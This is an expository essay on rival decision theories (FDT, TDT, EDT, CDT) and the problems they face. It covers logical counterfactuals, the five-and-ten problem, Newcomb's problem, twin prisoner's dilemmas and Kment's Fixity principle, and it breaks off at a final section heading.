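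*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the unusual recommendations of theories like FDT as a kind of cooperation with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory. An agent with two full boxes would still leave the $1,000 behind, but she would do so to keep to a plan that she would have wanted to make. On this view, the updateless theories do not correct EDT or CDT about which act is best once the boxes are in view. Schwarz agrees with EDT and CDT about that act, and argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that taking both boxes is rational even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

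## Whether a model containing computations can be built

An agent who follows TDT or FDT needs a graph showing what depends on the output of her computation. In Newcomb's problem, a reader can draw this graph because the story describes the predictor. Neither theory explains how an agent could draw one herself. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding these dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that until someone solves this problem, nobody can tell what FDT recommends even in its own central examples, so the theory is only a "promissory note".

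CDT has a milder version of the problem. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, an accurate model of a robot contains transistors but no variable labelled "act", so someone has to decide which transistor states make up the act. A graph for FDT also has to separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out, and show how the output of one algorithm affects the outputs of others.

### Supposing something impossible

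If a deterministic program returns "both boxes" for a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. An agent who sets her output to "one box" may therefore be supposing a contradiction. A statement about what would be true if a computation had a different output is called a logical counterfactual.

The standard theory of counterfactuals, which Stalnaker and Lewis developed, does not help here. On this theory, "if A were true, B would be true" is true when B holds in those worlds, among the possible worlds where A holds, that are most like ours. If A is impossible, it holds in no possible world, so the conditional is automatically true. "If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, a sound calculator would show 7337" is then true, but so is "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, a sound calculator would show 12". An agent who relied on this theory would conclude that an output she is not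 going to give would both make her a millionaire and leave her with nothing.

Some philosophers add impossible worlds, in which contradictions can be true, and also rank these by similarity to ours. The two statements about the calculator can then differ in truth value, but whether they do depends on the ranking. MacAskill finds that the closest world he can imagine in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have mathematics, and therefore laws of nature, radically unlike ours. Or every statement would be true there, since anything follows from a contradiction. Neither is a world in which an agent takes one box and finds a million dollars.

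Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an agent cannot avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. The predictor forecast the output of the function she actually has, so the forecast stays the same if she imagines replacing only her own function. For the forecast to change too, she has to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it had a different output, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

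Defenders of causal models that contain computations reply that the difficulty of building one is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians already reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position, because she does not yet know which of her outputs is impossible. She also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a particular prediction would differ if her output did, and people seem able to answer such questions.

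They add that CDT has a similar problem in a deterministic world, where the agent can physically perform only one act and must still imagine performing others. This fairly answers the complaint that FDT requires a mysterious kind of control. But the parallel is incomplete, because no consistent world contains the same function giving a different output for the same input. A world in which the agent's hand moves differently is consistent, even if its past or its laws differ slightly from ours.

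The comparison with mathematicians is also limited because they find out what follows from a conjecture through proofs, and a proof can be a bad guide to what would happen if an agent chose differently.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent who can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the $10. Suppose the agent is a program that knows its own source code. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with, so that U is always equal to A. The program searches for proofs of sentences of the form

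(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none after a long but limited search, it takes the $10.

The arrows here stand for the conditional used in ordinary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Any conditional whose first part describes an act the program does not perform is therefore true. Let S be the sentence in which x is 5 and y is 0. The program then goes wrong as follows.

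1. Suppose S has a proof that the program can find. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the $5.
2. A is then 5 and U is 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. A is not 10, so the second half of S is also true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The program's own system of proof can establish this by following the first three steps.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a system of this kind that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

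The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. It has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, but this conditional is true in the logical sense only because the program does not take the $10. A more careful program would find no error in the reasoning, and *Embedded Agency* notes that more thinking would not correct the choice.

The original form of Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, while a real program can search only for short ones. Critch (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited memory and time in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, so the difficulty also arises when computing power is limited.

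Benja Fallenstein first pointed out the danger of such spurious proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* illustrates it with an agent that receives its proofs from outside. When given a proof that some act is best, the agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, performs the act. Someone malicious can then supply a valid proof that a bad act is best, because the agent's acceptance of the proof makes its conclusion true.

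A sceptic in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the agent is set up to fail, because an agent programmed to look only for a proof of S, and to act only when it finds one, can never take the $10. The objection is reasonable for that version, but the program above takes the $10 by default and still fails. How an agent searches for proofs does matter, however.

### Repairing the search

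Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that considers outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the available policies and adopts the first one for which it can prove "if my output is this policy, the outcome is that". With the two bills, the program first looks for a way to get $10. Proving that taking the $5 leads to $10 would mean proving that the program does not take the $5. But any such proof would make the program take the $5, and the proof system would contradict itself, so a consistent system contains no such proof. The program then considers taking the $10, easily proves that this leads to $10, and takes it.

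Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general result that this procedure, when it evaluates its own options, finds the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. But the procedure needs a device that can always tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do, so they offer it as a definition of the best policy rather than a practical program. It is also not useful for outcomes that depend on chance, because it searches for proofs of particular outcomes, not for probabilities.

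The procedure fails when it evaluates the options of a different program. Suppose a program always outputs "low", and the outputs "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program does not output "medium", and therefore that if it did, the outcome would be worth 3. The procedure may then name "medium" as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program has any more options than a rock with the word "Low" written on it.

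Another repair is the chicken rule. A comment on the sceptic's post gives a version in which the agent takes the $10 if it proves that it will take the $5. More generally, the agent performs any act that it proves it will not perform. If its proof system is consistent, the agent then cannot prove in advance which acts it will reject.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses a third repair, which keeps the agent's source code out of the system it uses for proofs. The system can no longer prove S, because it has no information about how the agent would react to the proof. One participant notes that this restores a barrier between the agent's decision and everything else. The agent then takes the $10, but it can no longer prove that an identical program will make the same choice, and such proofs were the reason for including computations in the model.

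Even when arithmetic cannot prove that an agent will reject an act, it may prove something misleading about that act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that chooses between 1 and 2. Choosing 2 yields 5. Choosing 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and nothing otherwise. The agent chooses 1 only if arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10.

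If arithmetic proved this, it could also prove that the agent chooses 1 and receives 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The agent therefore finds no proof, chooses 2 and receives 5. But the same argument can be carried out within arithmetic, so arithmetic can prove that if the agent chooses 1, arithmetic is inconsistent and the agent gets nothing. Most people would say that choosing 1 would have paid 10, because the agent's choice cannot make arithmetic inconsistent.

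Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that proof lengths might identify the real logical counterfactuals. Roughly, a conditional would be trustworthy if its proof was much shorter than any proof that its first part was false. In this example, the misleading conditional has a short proof, and arithmetic has no proof that the agent will not choose 1, because such a proof would also establish arithmetic's own consistency. The misleading conditional therefore passes the test.

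Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the difficulty. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them, by simulating a market in which traders bet on the statements. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that uses these probabilities to evaluate its acts. A trader can bet that an act would turn out badly if the agent performed it. The agent believes this and chooses a different act, so the bet never settles. The trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round.

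The proposed repair has the agent occasionally perform every act at random, so that it learns what happens. In Newcomb's problem, what it learns depends on whether the predictor foresees these experiments. Suppose the agent usually takes both boxes. If the predictor cannot foresee the rare occasions when the agent takes only the opaque box, the agent will find that box empty every time and conclude that taking it alone is worthless. Such unforeseen experiments resemble a randomised trial, which measures an act's causal effects, and they lead the agent to the causal theorist's answer of taking both boxes.

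### What depends on the agent's computation

An agent who could reason about a different output would still need to know what else would be different. The easiest case is an exact copy. Soares and Levinstein have an agent assume that all implementations of the same function give the same result, even in her counterfactuals. But she must first recognise the copy, and Soares and Fallenstein ask how she would do this if the other program were in a different programming language or its author had disguised it. No general method exists for deciding whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function.

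A rough simulation is harder to represent because it does not compute exactly the same function as the agent. Soares and Fallenstein's opponent, who matches the agent 80 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite, is easy to represent because its choice depends only on the agent's algorithm and a separate source of chance. A real predictor might instead have an incomplete model of the agent. The agent needs to know how likely the forecast is to be different if the agent's output is different, and cannot learn this from the predictor's record. If 99 per cent of people took both boxes, a predictor who always forecast "both" would be right 99 per cent of the time without examining anyone.

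A person who reasons similarly is even harder to model. Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to a woman who would value getting fit at $1,000,000 but gains $1,000 each time she skips the gym. If her decision this week is relevantly like her decision next week, she should assume she will make the same choice both times, so she should go. But FDT has a separate variable for each set of observations, and her observations will differ next week because she will remember this week's visit. The graph therefore needs an arrow or some other connection between the two variables, and FDT provides no test for which differences are relevant.

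The same is true of two strangers who have read the same books on decision theory. A probability distribution over the outputs of different computations could represent how strongly one person's conclusion bears on another's. Yudkowsky's original paper on TDT does not specify this distribution.

When the agent and its environment are programs, proofs can find some of the connections between the agent's decision and the rest of the environment. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure treats the whole environment as a program that contains the agent's code. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it can prove that the payoff is 2 if its output is "cooperate" and 1 if its output is "defect". The link between the agent's output and the twin's is derived in the proof, so nobody has to specify it beforehand.

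Löb's theorem can connect even programs with different code. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. If the statement "both cooperate" is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates, so the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable, and both programs cooperate. Critch shows that agents with limited resources can cooperate by writing proofs about one another. This method works for programs that can read each other's code and were written to respond to proofs, but it does not extend to people.

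It can also be unclear which of two reasoners depends on the other. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and a program that can simulate the human each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human reasons that the program will predict his number and choose the best response, so he writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1. Each player has reasoned about the other, but the program treats the human's number as fixed and does worse because of its greater ability to predict.

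MacAskill objects that most predictors would not depend on the agent's computation. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, know how the agent has chosen before, or paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. In such cases FDT would recommend taking both boxes, although MacAskill thinks the case for taking one does not depend on the predictor's method. A defender of FDT can accept this recommendation, as Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill. Even an evidential agent takes both boxes if she knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor considered nothing else, as with the predictor who judged people by their handwriting.

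MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose some feature of the agent's brain makes her likely to take one box and also, by a purely physical route, puts money in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If another agent instead looks at that feature and puts the money in if it indicates that she will take only one box, FDT presumably recommends taking one. MacAskill sees no reason why the second agent should matter so much, especially since one could gradually simplify that agent until it was only a mechanism.

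Part of this complaint applies to every decision theory. A small change in the odds can also make a causal agent switch acts, and an FDT agent who is unsure how the prediction works will value one-boxing a little less as the dependence becomes less likely. A defender should say that the second agent matters only if it works out what the first agent's reasoning will conclude. If it just reads the brain feature like a gauge, it depends on her reasoning no more than the mechanism does. But this answer requires a way to classify intermediate cases.

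### Which function a process computes

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes compute the same function. He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country that shows a minus sign whenever ours would not, and no minus sign whenever ours would. The foreign calculator works out the negative of each sum if the sign means there what it means here, but does the same sums as ours in different notation if the sign means the opposite. MacAskill holds that which function it computes depends on how people interpret the display, not on anything in the machine. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would also depend on interpretation, so FDT would recommend taking one box under some interpretations and two under others.

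The calculators themselves pose little difficulty. Anyone who knows how they are built and learns that 6288 + 1048 is 7336 can predict both displays, whatever the minus sign means. Likewise, the agent needs to know how a forecast varies with her output, not whether the forecast counts as the same output in another notation.

A more serious and general worry is that almost any process could count as performing the agent's computation. Most accounts require only that some scheme match the process's physical states to the steps of the computation, and a complicated enough scheme can do this for almost any process. MacAskill imagines that part of the US economy matches the agent's algorithm. To suppose that her algorithm had a different output, the agent would then have to suppose that the economy was different too, which is clearly irrelevant to her choice.

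One common restriction is that the scheme must also work for inputs the process did not receive. A calculator that shows 7336 would also have shown the right answers to other sums, while the economy would presumably not have followed the agent's algorithm if her evidence had been different. This restriction excludes many accidental matches, though it may still leave several functions that each process could be computing. For example, a calculator that fails on very large numbers might be a faulty adding machine or a perfect machine for a slightly different function.

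In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski says that the problems behind this indeterminacy also affect other decision theories. Anyone who thinks that being in pain is performing a certain computation, for example, needs there to be a fact about which computation a brain performs. This gives many philosophers a reason to look for an account of such facts, but it does not provide one, and CDT can tell an agent to take both boxes without such an account.

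Another reply is that the graph represents the agent's beliefs, so it need not match a single correct division of the world into computations. The probabilities in any decision problem also depend on the agent's beliefs, but evidence constrains most of them. If nothing similar constrains the arrows between computations, two agents with the same evidence could draw different graphs without either being mistaken.

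### Evidence for a logical arrow

A dietician can find out whether bananas cause migraines by handing them out at random, but an experimenter can't vary the value of 6288 + 1048 in this way. She can damage one calculator, which changes one display. She can type in different numbers, but then the calculator computes a different sum. She can also change the design at the factory, which affects every calculator made there afterwards but not one built independently on the other side of the universe.

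MacDermott and colleagues concede that FDT has an "epistemic problem" because nobody can yet explain how an FDT agent could find out what she needs to know, even in principle. They say an explanation would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

Assigning policies at random helps in Newcomb's problem but not in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter could give people different policies before the predictor examines them and see how the prediction depends on the policy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other program stays the same if she changes only one, and their choices match if she changes both. She therefore has to decide in advance which programs to change together, which is what she hoped the experiment would tell her.

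Observation can still make some graphs more plausible than others. If a predictor correctly forecasts that certain Scots will take both boxes, she is not relying on nationality alone. If she also correctly predicts people's choices in new problems that require several steps of reasoning, she is probably following their reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and considering what this implies for their choices. An agent can learn from such evidence how well a predictor tracks her reasoning, but she still needs the missing theory to conclude that the prediction *would have been* different if she had reasoned to a different answer.

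The partial results since 2015 have not produced such a model, and the argument about FDT continues. A June 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, presents itself as a comprehensive case against the theory.

### Conditioning on the output

In reply to Yudkowsky's 2009 posts, Wei Dai suggested a way to do without the arrows. An agent whose program is S considers a strategy T by provisionally adding the axiom that S is equivalent to T. She then revises the probabilities of all the mathematical statements she is unsure about and calculates her expected utility. If a twin also runs S, she infers that the twin will follow T. Dai thought this was simpler than intervening and asked what advantage Yudkowsky's method had.

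In effect, Dai's version replaces do(output = a) in TDT's formula with ordinary conditioning on the output:

expected utility of a = Σ P(o | s, output = a) × U(o)

The two rules, intervening on the output and conditioning on it, agree in the ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the connections that matter lead from the output to other things. They can differ when something else influences the output, because an agent who conditions treats her output as evidence about its causes and an agent who intervenes does not.

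In the chewing-gum problem, conditioning and intervening both lead the agent to chew if she knows whether she has the craving and the gene influences her decision only through it. If she cannot tell whether she has the craving, chewing is again evidence that she has the gene, so she abstains if she conditions on her decision. She still chews if she intervenes on it, provided that she can identify the variable for her own output.

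Complete knowledge of the starting state does not always remove the difference. Suppose an agent may bet that a certain large number is prime. She wins $10 if it is prime and loses $10 if it is not, and she initially thinks the two equally likely. She also knows that she reasons carefully about such bets and wins 95 per cent of those she accepts. Conditional on her output being "bet", the number is prime with probability 0.95, and betting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = $9. She might therefore bet without doing any arithmetic, although her good record depends on doing it.

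If she intervenes on her output, the number is still prime with probability 0.5, and the bet is worth nothing until she has checked. In a similar example from Gary Drescher, a pedestrian who crosses the street only when it is safe could reason that if she were to cross, it would be safe. Intervening on the output blocks this reasoning, which is the main advantage of Yudkowsky's method. An agent's reasons influence her output, so the output can be evidence that she had good reasons for it, but she should not use that evidence in place of the reasons.

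Conditioning also becomes undefined when the agent is certain what her output will be. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT in a note, but say they lack a definition of conditional probability that works for false statements of logic. Dai's provisional axiom has a similar difficulty. If the agent can already prove that S is not equivalent to T, adding the axiom produces a contradiction from which anything follows, as in the five-and-ten problem. An intervention would still be defined if the agent had a graph in which to make it.

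## Whether the model settles which choice rule is rational

Suppose someone solved these problems and gave the agent an accurate graph of Newcomb's problem, with a variable for her own decision. She might then argue as follows.

1. An accurate model of the problem contains her deciding, and the prediction depends on it.
2. A rational agent uses an accurate model.
3. Therefore a rational agent takes one box, as Spohn and Yudkowsky recommend.

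The conclusion does not follow, because the premises describe what the model contains, but the agent also needs a rule for using it. The missing premise is that she should compare her options by setting the variable for her decision, rather than by setting or conditioning on her act.

Yudkowsky argues for both the graphs and the rule, but acknowledges that using the graphs "does not commit one to espousing the timeless decision algorithm". The same two graphs support three different pairs of recommendations, shown here for an agent who cannot tell whether she craves gum.

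| What the agent does with the graph | Newcomb's problem | Chewing gum |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on her act | One box | Abstain |
| Sets her act | Both boxes | Chew |
| Sets the output of her computation | One box | Chew |

The mathematics of expected utility doesn't settle which choice rule is rational. James Joyce's 1999 representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the theorem covers EDT, CDT and FDT alike. Joyce concluded that evidential and causal theorists agree about how to value prospects and disagree only about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate her acts. Adding variables to the causal graph gives her more standpoints to choose from.

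Dominance does not settle the matter either. Taking both boxes dominates only if the agent holds the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If she instead holds fixed how the prediction depends on her decision, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. An evidential theorist could define a third kind of dominance, on which abstaining from gum dominates chewing it. Since each rule has its own version of dominance, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge decision theories by how well the agents who follow them do.

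### The argument from riches

Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and another 1,000 take both. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, 990 of the one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and ten leave with nothing. Of the two-boxers, 990 leave with $1,000 and ten with $1,001,000. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. One-boxers ask how a choice rule that leaves people with so much less money can be the rational one.

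Two-boxers answer that the two groups did not have the same opportunities. Most one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers had a choice between nothing and $1,000. Among the 1,000 people whose opaque box was full, the ten who took both boxes did best. Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce all defended two-boxing this way. They held that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that rational people cannot avoid being poor if someone has arranged it.

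The simple comparison of averages also counts against TDT, which recommends chewing gum even though about 81 per cent of the people who chew die of abscesses, compared with about 20 per cent of those who abstain. Defenders of TDT therefore have to compare people by the *rule* they follow rather than by the act they perform. If genes have no influence on which decision theory people adopt, half the followers of each theory carry the harmful gene. Followers of TDT all chew, and 48.5 per cent of them die. Followers of EDT who don't know their own cravings all abstain, and 55 per cent of them die. By this measure, TDT does better than EDT in the gum problem and better than CDT in the problem with the boxes.

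But an agent in front of the boxes is not choosing which rule she has followed up to now. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a post from a long online exchange with a defender of FDT, says that nobody disputes that one-boxers are better off on average. It argues that a decision theory should specify what is rational for someone already in the situation, not which kind of person to be. A follower of TDT will reply that she is choosing what her present reasoning concludes, not her past rule, and that the predictor's forecast depends on that conclusion. The argument from riches can persuade someone who already accepts this description of her choice, but accepting the description means accepting the argument's missing premise.

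### Problems in which only the decision matters

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad decision theory. Under an imaginary "alphabetical decision theory", people choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could give a fortune to everyone who follows this theory and punish everyone else, but the theory would still be foolish.

They deny that Newcomb's problem is like this. The predictor will fill the opaque box if she predicts that a person will take only that box, whether the person's reason is EDT, FDT, a superstition or a dislike of transparent boxes. Yudkowsky calls a problem decision-determined when the agent's payoff depends only on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on the procedure used to decide. Yudkowsky and Soares use "fair" for much the same class of problems. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair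 problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, provided that the agent's beliefs are accurate.

The restriction excludes some obvious tricks, such as a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. FDT loses in both cases, but no theory could win against every such mind reader.

Fairness is harder to define exactly. Suppose a referee keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the FDT agent always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent may win. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is intuitively unfair, and that one should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of herself. They do not know a general way to convert an unfair problem into such a counterpart.

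Even a precise definition of a fair problem would leave a dispute about which problems should count. A causal theorist could compare theories only on problems in which the payoff depends solely on what an act physically causes. No theory does better than CDT on those problems, and they exclude Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their wider class by saying that agents can't control which decision procedure they have but can control what they decide. Two-boxers agree, and add that agents can't control what somebody predicted yesterday. Deciding which comparison is fair therefore requires a view about what an agent's choice can be said to determine, which the comparison was supposed to help settle.

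### Choosing to become a different kind of agent

Yudkowsky also argues that EDT and CDT fail by their own standards, because an agent who followed either theory and could change how she chooses would decide to imitate a TDT agent in a large class of problems.

He illustrates the advantage of binding oneself with a game from Edward McClennen. Row moves first and Column second, and each cell lists Row's payoff and then Column's.

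| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row has done. Row can foresee this, so he plays D and each of them gets 2. If Column could bind herself beforehand to answer No-D with No-U, Row would play No-D, and he would get 4 and she would get 3. But once Row has played No-D, Column would gain by breaking her resolution and playing U, which would give her 4.

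A causal agent in Column's position would change herself before Row moves, because the change would cause Row to play No-D. But she would not turn herself into a TDT agent. Like the program that can rewrite itself before or after the copying, she would change only how she responds to predictors who have not yet examined her. In the standard problem, the predictor has finished examining the agent before she begins to deliberate, so the argument does not show that a causal agent would give up two-boxing there.

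EDT has a similar limit. Before any letter about termites arrives, an evidential agent would want to bind herself to refuse the blackmailer, but once she has the letter, she would rather pay.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT agents, by contrast, do not want to modify themselves in fair problems, as far as anyone knows. Many people find this kind of stability attractive in a theory of rational choice. But a person can have good reasons to acquire a bad habit of thought. In his own summary of the two-boxers' case, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that pays people to believe the sky is green. Someone who could make herself believe it might be wise to take the money, even though the belief would still be false.

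A one-boxer can answer that bribes for believing the sky is green are rare, while a reliable disposition to keep agreements benefits an agent in many situations. This makes the self-modification argument stronger as advice about character. How strongly it counts against CDT as a theory of acts still depends on whether acting from a good disposition is always rational, which causal theorists deny.

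### Exact copies

The case of exact copies gives the most direct argument against CDT, because nobody in it rewards or punishes an agent for how it thinks. In the strictest version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent is a deterministic program, and its copy in a distant room receives exactly the same inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money.

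If the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the copy will send the money, CDT values sending at $10,000 and taking at $11,000. Yet unless a computer breaks down, the two programs will do the same thing. Whatever the agent writes on a whiteboard in its room will appear on the copy's whiteboard, and the agent could not make the two boards differ even if someone offered it $10 million to do so. The only possible results are $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each, so the agent should not expect $10,000 if it sends the money.

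This comes close to supplying the missing premise. It suggests that an agent should never evaluate an act by imagining something she knows cannot happen. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about CDT in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. A causal agent who leaves with $1,000 will say she would have left with nothing had she taken one box, which would require the perfect predictor to have made a mistake.

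A causal theorist can reply that the $10,000 is part of a comparison with something that will not happen, not a forecast. She too predicts that both programs will do the same. Such comparisons always depart from the facts somewhere. In a deterministic world, imagining a different act requires a different past or a breach of the laws of nature. Lewis thought that we should keep the past almost unchanged and suppose a small violation of the laws, a "miracle", shortly before the act, in which case the copy still does what it was always going to do.

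Many people still find it absurd to take the $1,000. They may be right, but this doesn't favour FDT over EDT, which also recommends sending the money. The conviction also weakens as the copies become less alike. If a light shows the agent that the copy has already chosen, the two have received different inputs. An agent that responds by reasoning "its choice is made, so I may as well take the money" may have broken the connection between its choice and the copy's.

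An agent could rehearse with play money to test how robust the connection is between her choice and the contents of the box, or between her choice and the gene. In Newcomb's problem, she could change her mind at the last moment, or decide by the number of letters in her next sentence. If the play box always matched her choice, she would begin to feel that she could decide what was in it. In the gum problem, suppose that half of all people have the gene and that she could be born again and again, choosing each time whether to chew. If she abstained in a million lives and never had the gene, the proportion of carriers would no longer be half. So either her choice influences how common the gene is, or the correlation disappears when people choose for arbitrary reasons. Rehearsal therefore supports treating the two problems differently, at least when the predictor is good enough to predict choices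 made for arbitrary reasons.

### Being the simulation

Some causal theorists have tried to take one box without changing their rule. If the predictor makes her forecast by running a detailed simulation, the agent may be unable to tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she thinks each equally likely, and cares only about how much money the real person gets. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, a gain of $1,000,000. If she is the real person, taking one box loses $1,000. On average she gains

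0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

and CDT recommends one box.

The calculation depends on her caring about somebody else's money. If she cares only about herself, and the predictor will switch off the simulation as soon as it has chosen, one-boxing gains her nothing if she is the simulation and loses her $1,000 if she is real, so she takes both boxes. CDT also still recommends taking the $1,000 to the two programs in separate rooms, because each may be unsure which one it is, but its goal is money for itself either way. And not every good predictor needs a simulation that could be unsure who it is.

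### Bets on the past

Arif Ahmed's defence of EDT uses cases without copies, predictors or computations. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses one in which an agent decides whether to raise her arm. She is certain that the world is deterministic and that she cannot affect the past or the laws. Each option counts as a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together rule out her raising her arm.

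| | Past and laws rule out raising it | Past and laws do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Let p be the probability that they rule it out. The act has no effect on p, so under CDT

raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

keep down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

and raising the arm is better by $9 for every value of p. But if she raises it, the past and the laws evidently did not rule this out, and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, they did rule it out, and she wins $1. Conditional probabilities give exactly these values, so an evidential agent keeps her arm down. Ahmed needs no new variable and no new rule to reach this answer.

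Kment agrees with Ahmed about the bet but thinks EDT gives bad advice in other problems. He thinks CDT goes wrong by valuing an act partly for results that the agent knows it cannot have. He proposes a principle called Fixity: if an agent is certain of a fact, and certain that her decision does not causally affect it, she must hold that fact fixed when she considers each of her options. In the bet, she is certain that raising her arm is possible only if the past and laws allow it, so she must treat raising it as a sure loss.

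Under his rule, the agent should assess each act on the assumption that the facts she cannot affect leave that act possible. This new rule is a hybrid of EDT and CDT. It implies that an agent who is certain that those facts determine her choice should follow EDT, and one who is certain that they don't should follow CDT. If she is unsure, she should take a weighted average of the two assessments.

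In Newcomb's problem, if an agent is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, the value of taking one box is $990,000 and the value of taking both is $11,000. If she is certain that they do not, and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. Kment therefore recommends one box in the first case and both boxes in the second. A slight suspicion of determinism is enough to favour one box. Suppose her probability that the past and the laws determine her choice is d, and that the two choices are equally likely if they do. Assuming that one-boxing is possible excludes the cases in which the past and the laws determine that she takes both boxes, and similarly for two-boxing, so the weight on EDT is d/(2 − d) for each act. One-boxing then has the higher value if d is more than about 0.002.

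Kment also answers a popular argument for two-boxing. Someone who could see into the opaque box would always want the agent to take both boxes, and it seems the agent should defer to a better-informed version of herself. Kment accepts this kind of deference, but he applies it to a self who knows *all* the facts the agent cannot affect. If those facts determine that the agent takes one box, her informed self could not evaluate taking both without giving up something she knows, so she would have no advice for the agent to follow.

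The rule has strange consequences. If the past and laws make one choice 99.99 per cent likely without determining it, the agent should take both boxes. If they determine the choice completely, she should take only one, and the value of doing so jumps from $500,000 to $990,000. Kment replies that the jump reflects a sudden change in her relevant beliefs. While both acts are possible, she learns nothing about the prediction by assuming that one of them is possible, but once only one is possible, she can infer from the same assumption which act she will perform.

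Another of his examples asks the agent to affirm or deny a deterministic law, L, and gives her 1 point for a true statement and nothing for a false one. She assigns the following probabilities:

- 0.6 that L is true and the past determines that she denies it
- 0.1 that L is true and the past determines that she affirms it
- 0.3 that L is false and leaves both acts open

To assess affirming L, she ignores the first possibility, and L then has probability 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. To assess denying L, she ignores the second, and the probability that L is false is then 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. Under Kment's rule, she should therefore deny L, a law she thinks is 70 per cent likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. In his example, affirming L is no evidence about whether it is true, so an evidential agent affirms it.

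Joyce responds differently to Ahmed's bets, arguing that an agent whose act is already determined is not really choosing, so she should deliberate on the assumption that her act is still open. Kment objects with a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false; betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. If the agent considers only the case where her choice is open, she will bet against determinism to win $1, even if she is nearly certain that determinism is true.

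Kment's principle shows that the argument from exact copies settles little. He accepts that an agent should not evaluate an act by imagining something she knows to be impossible, but in a deterministic world this leads him to EDT, not FDT. Under his rule, an agent in such a world who cannot tell whether she craves gum would abstain, because chewing would again be evidence that she has the gene.

### Termites and cosmic rays

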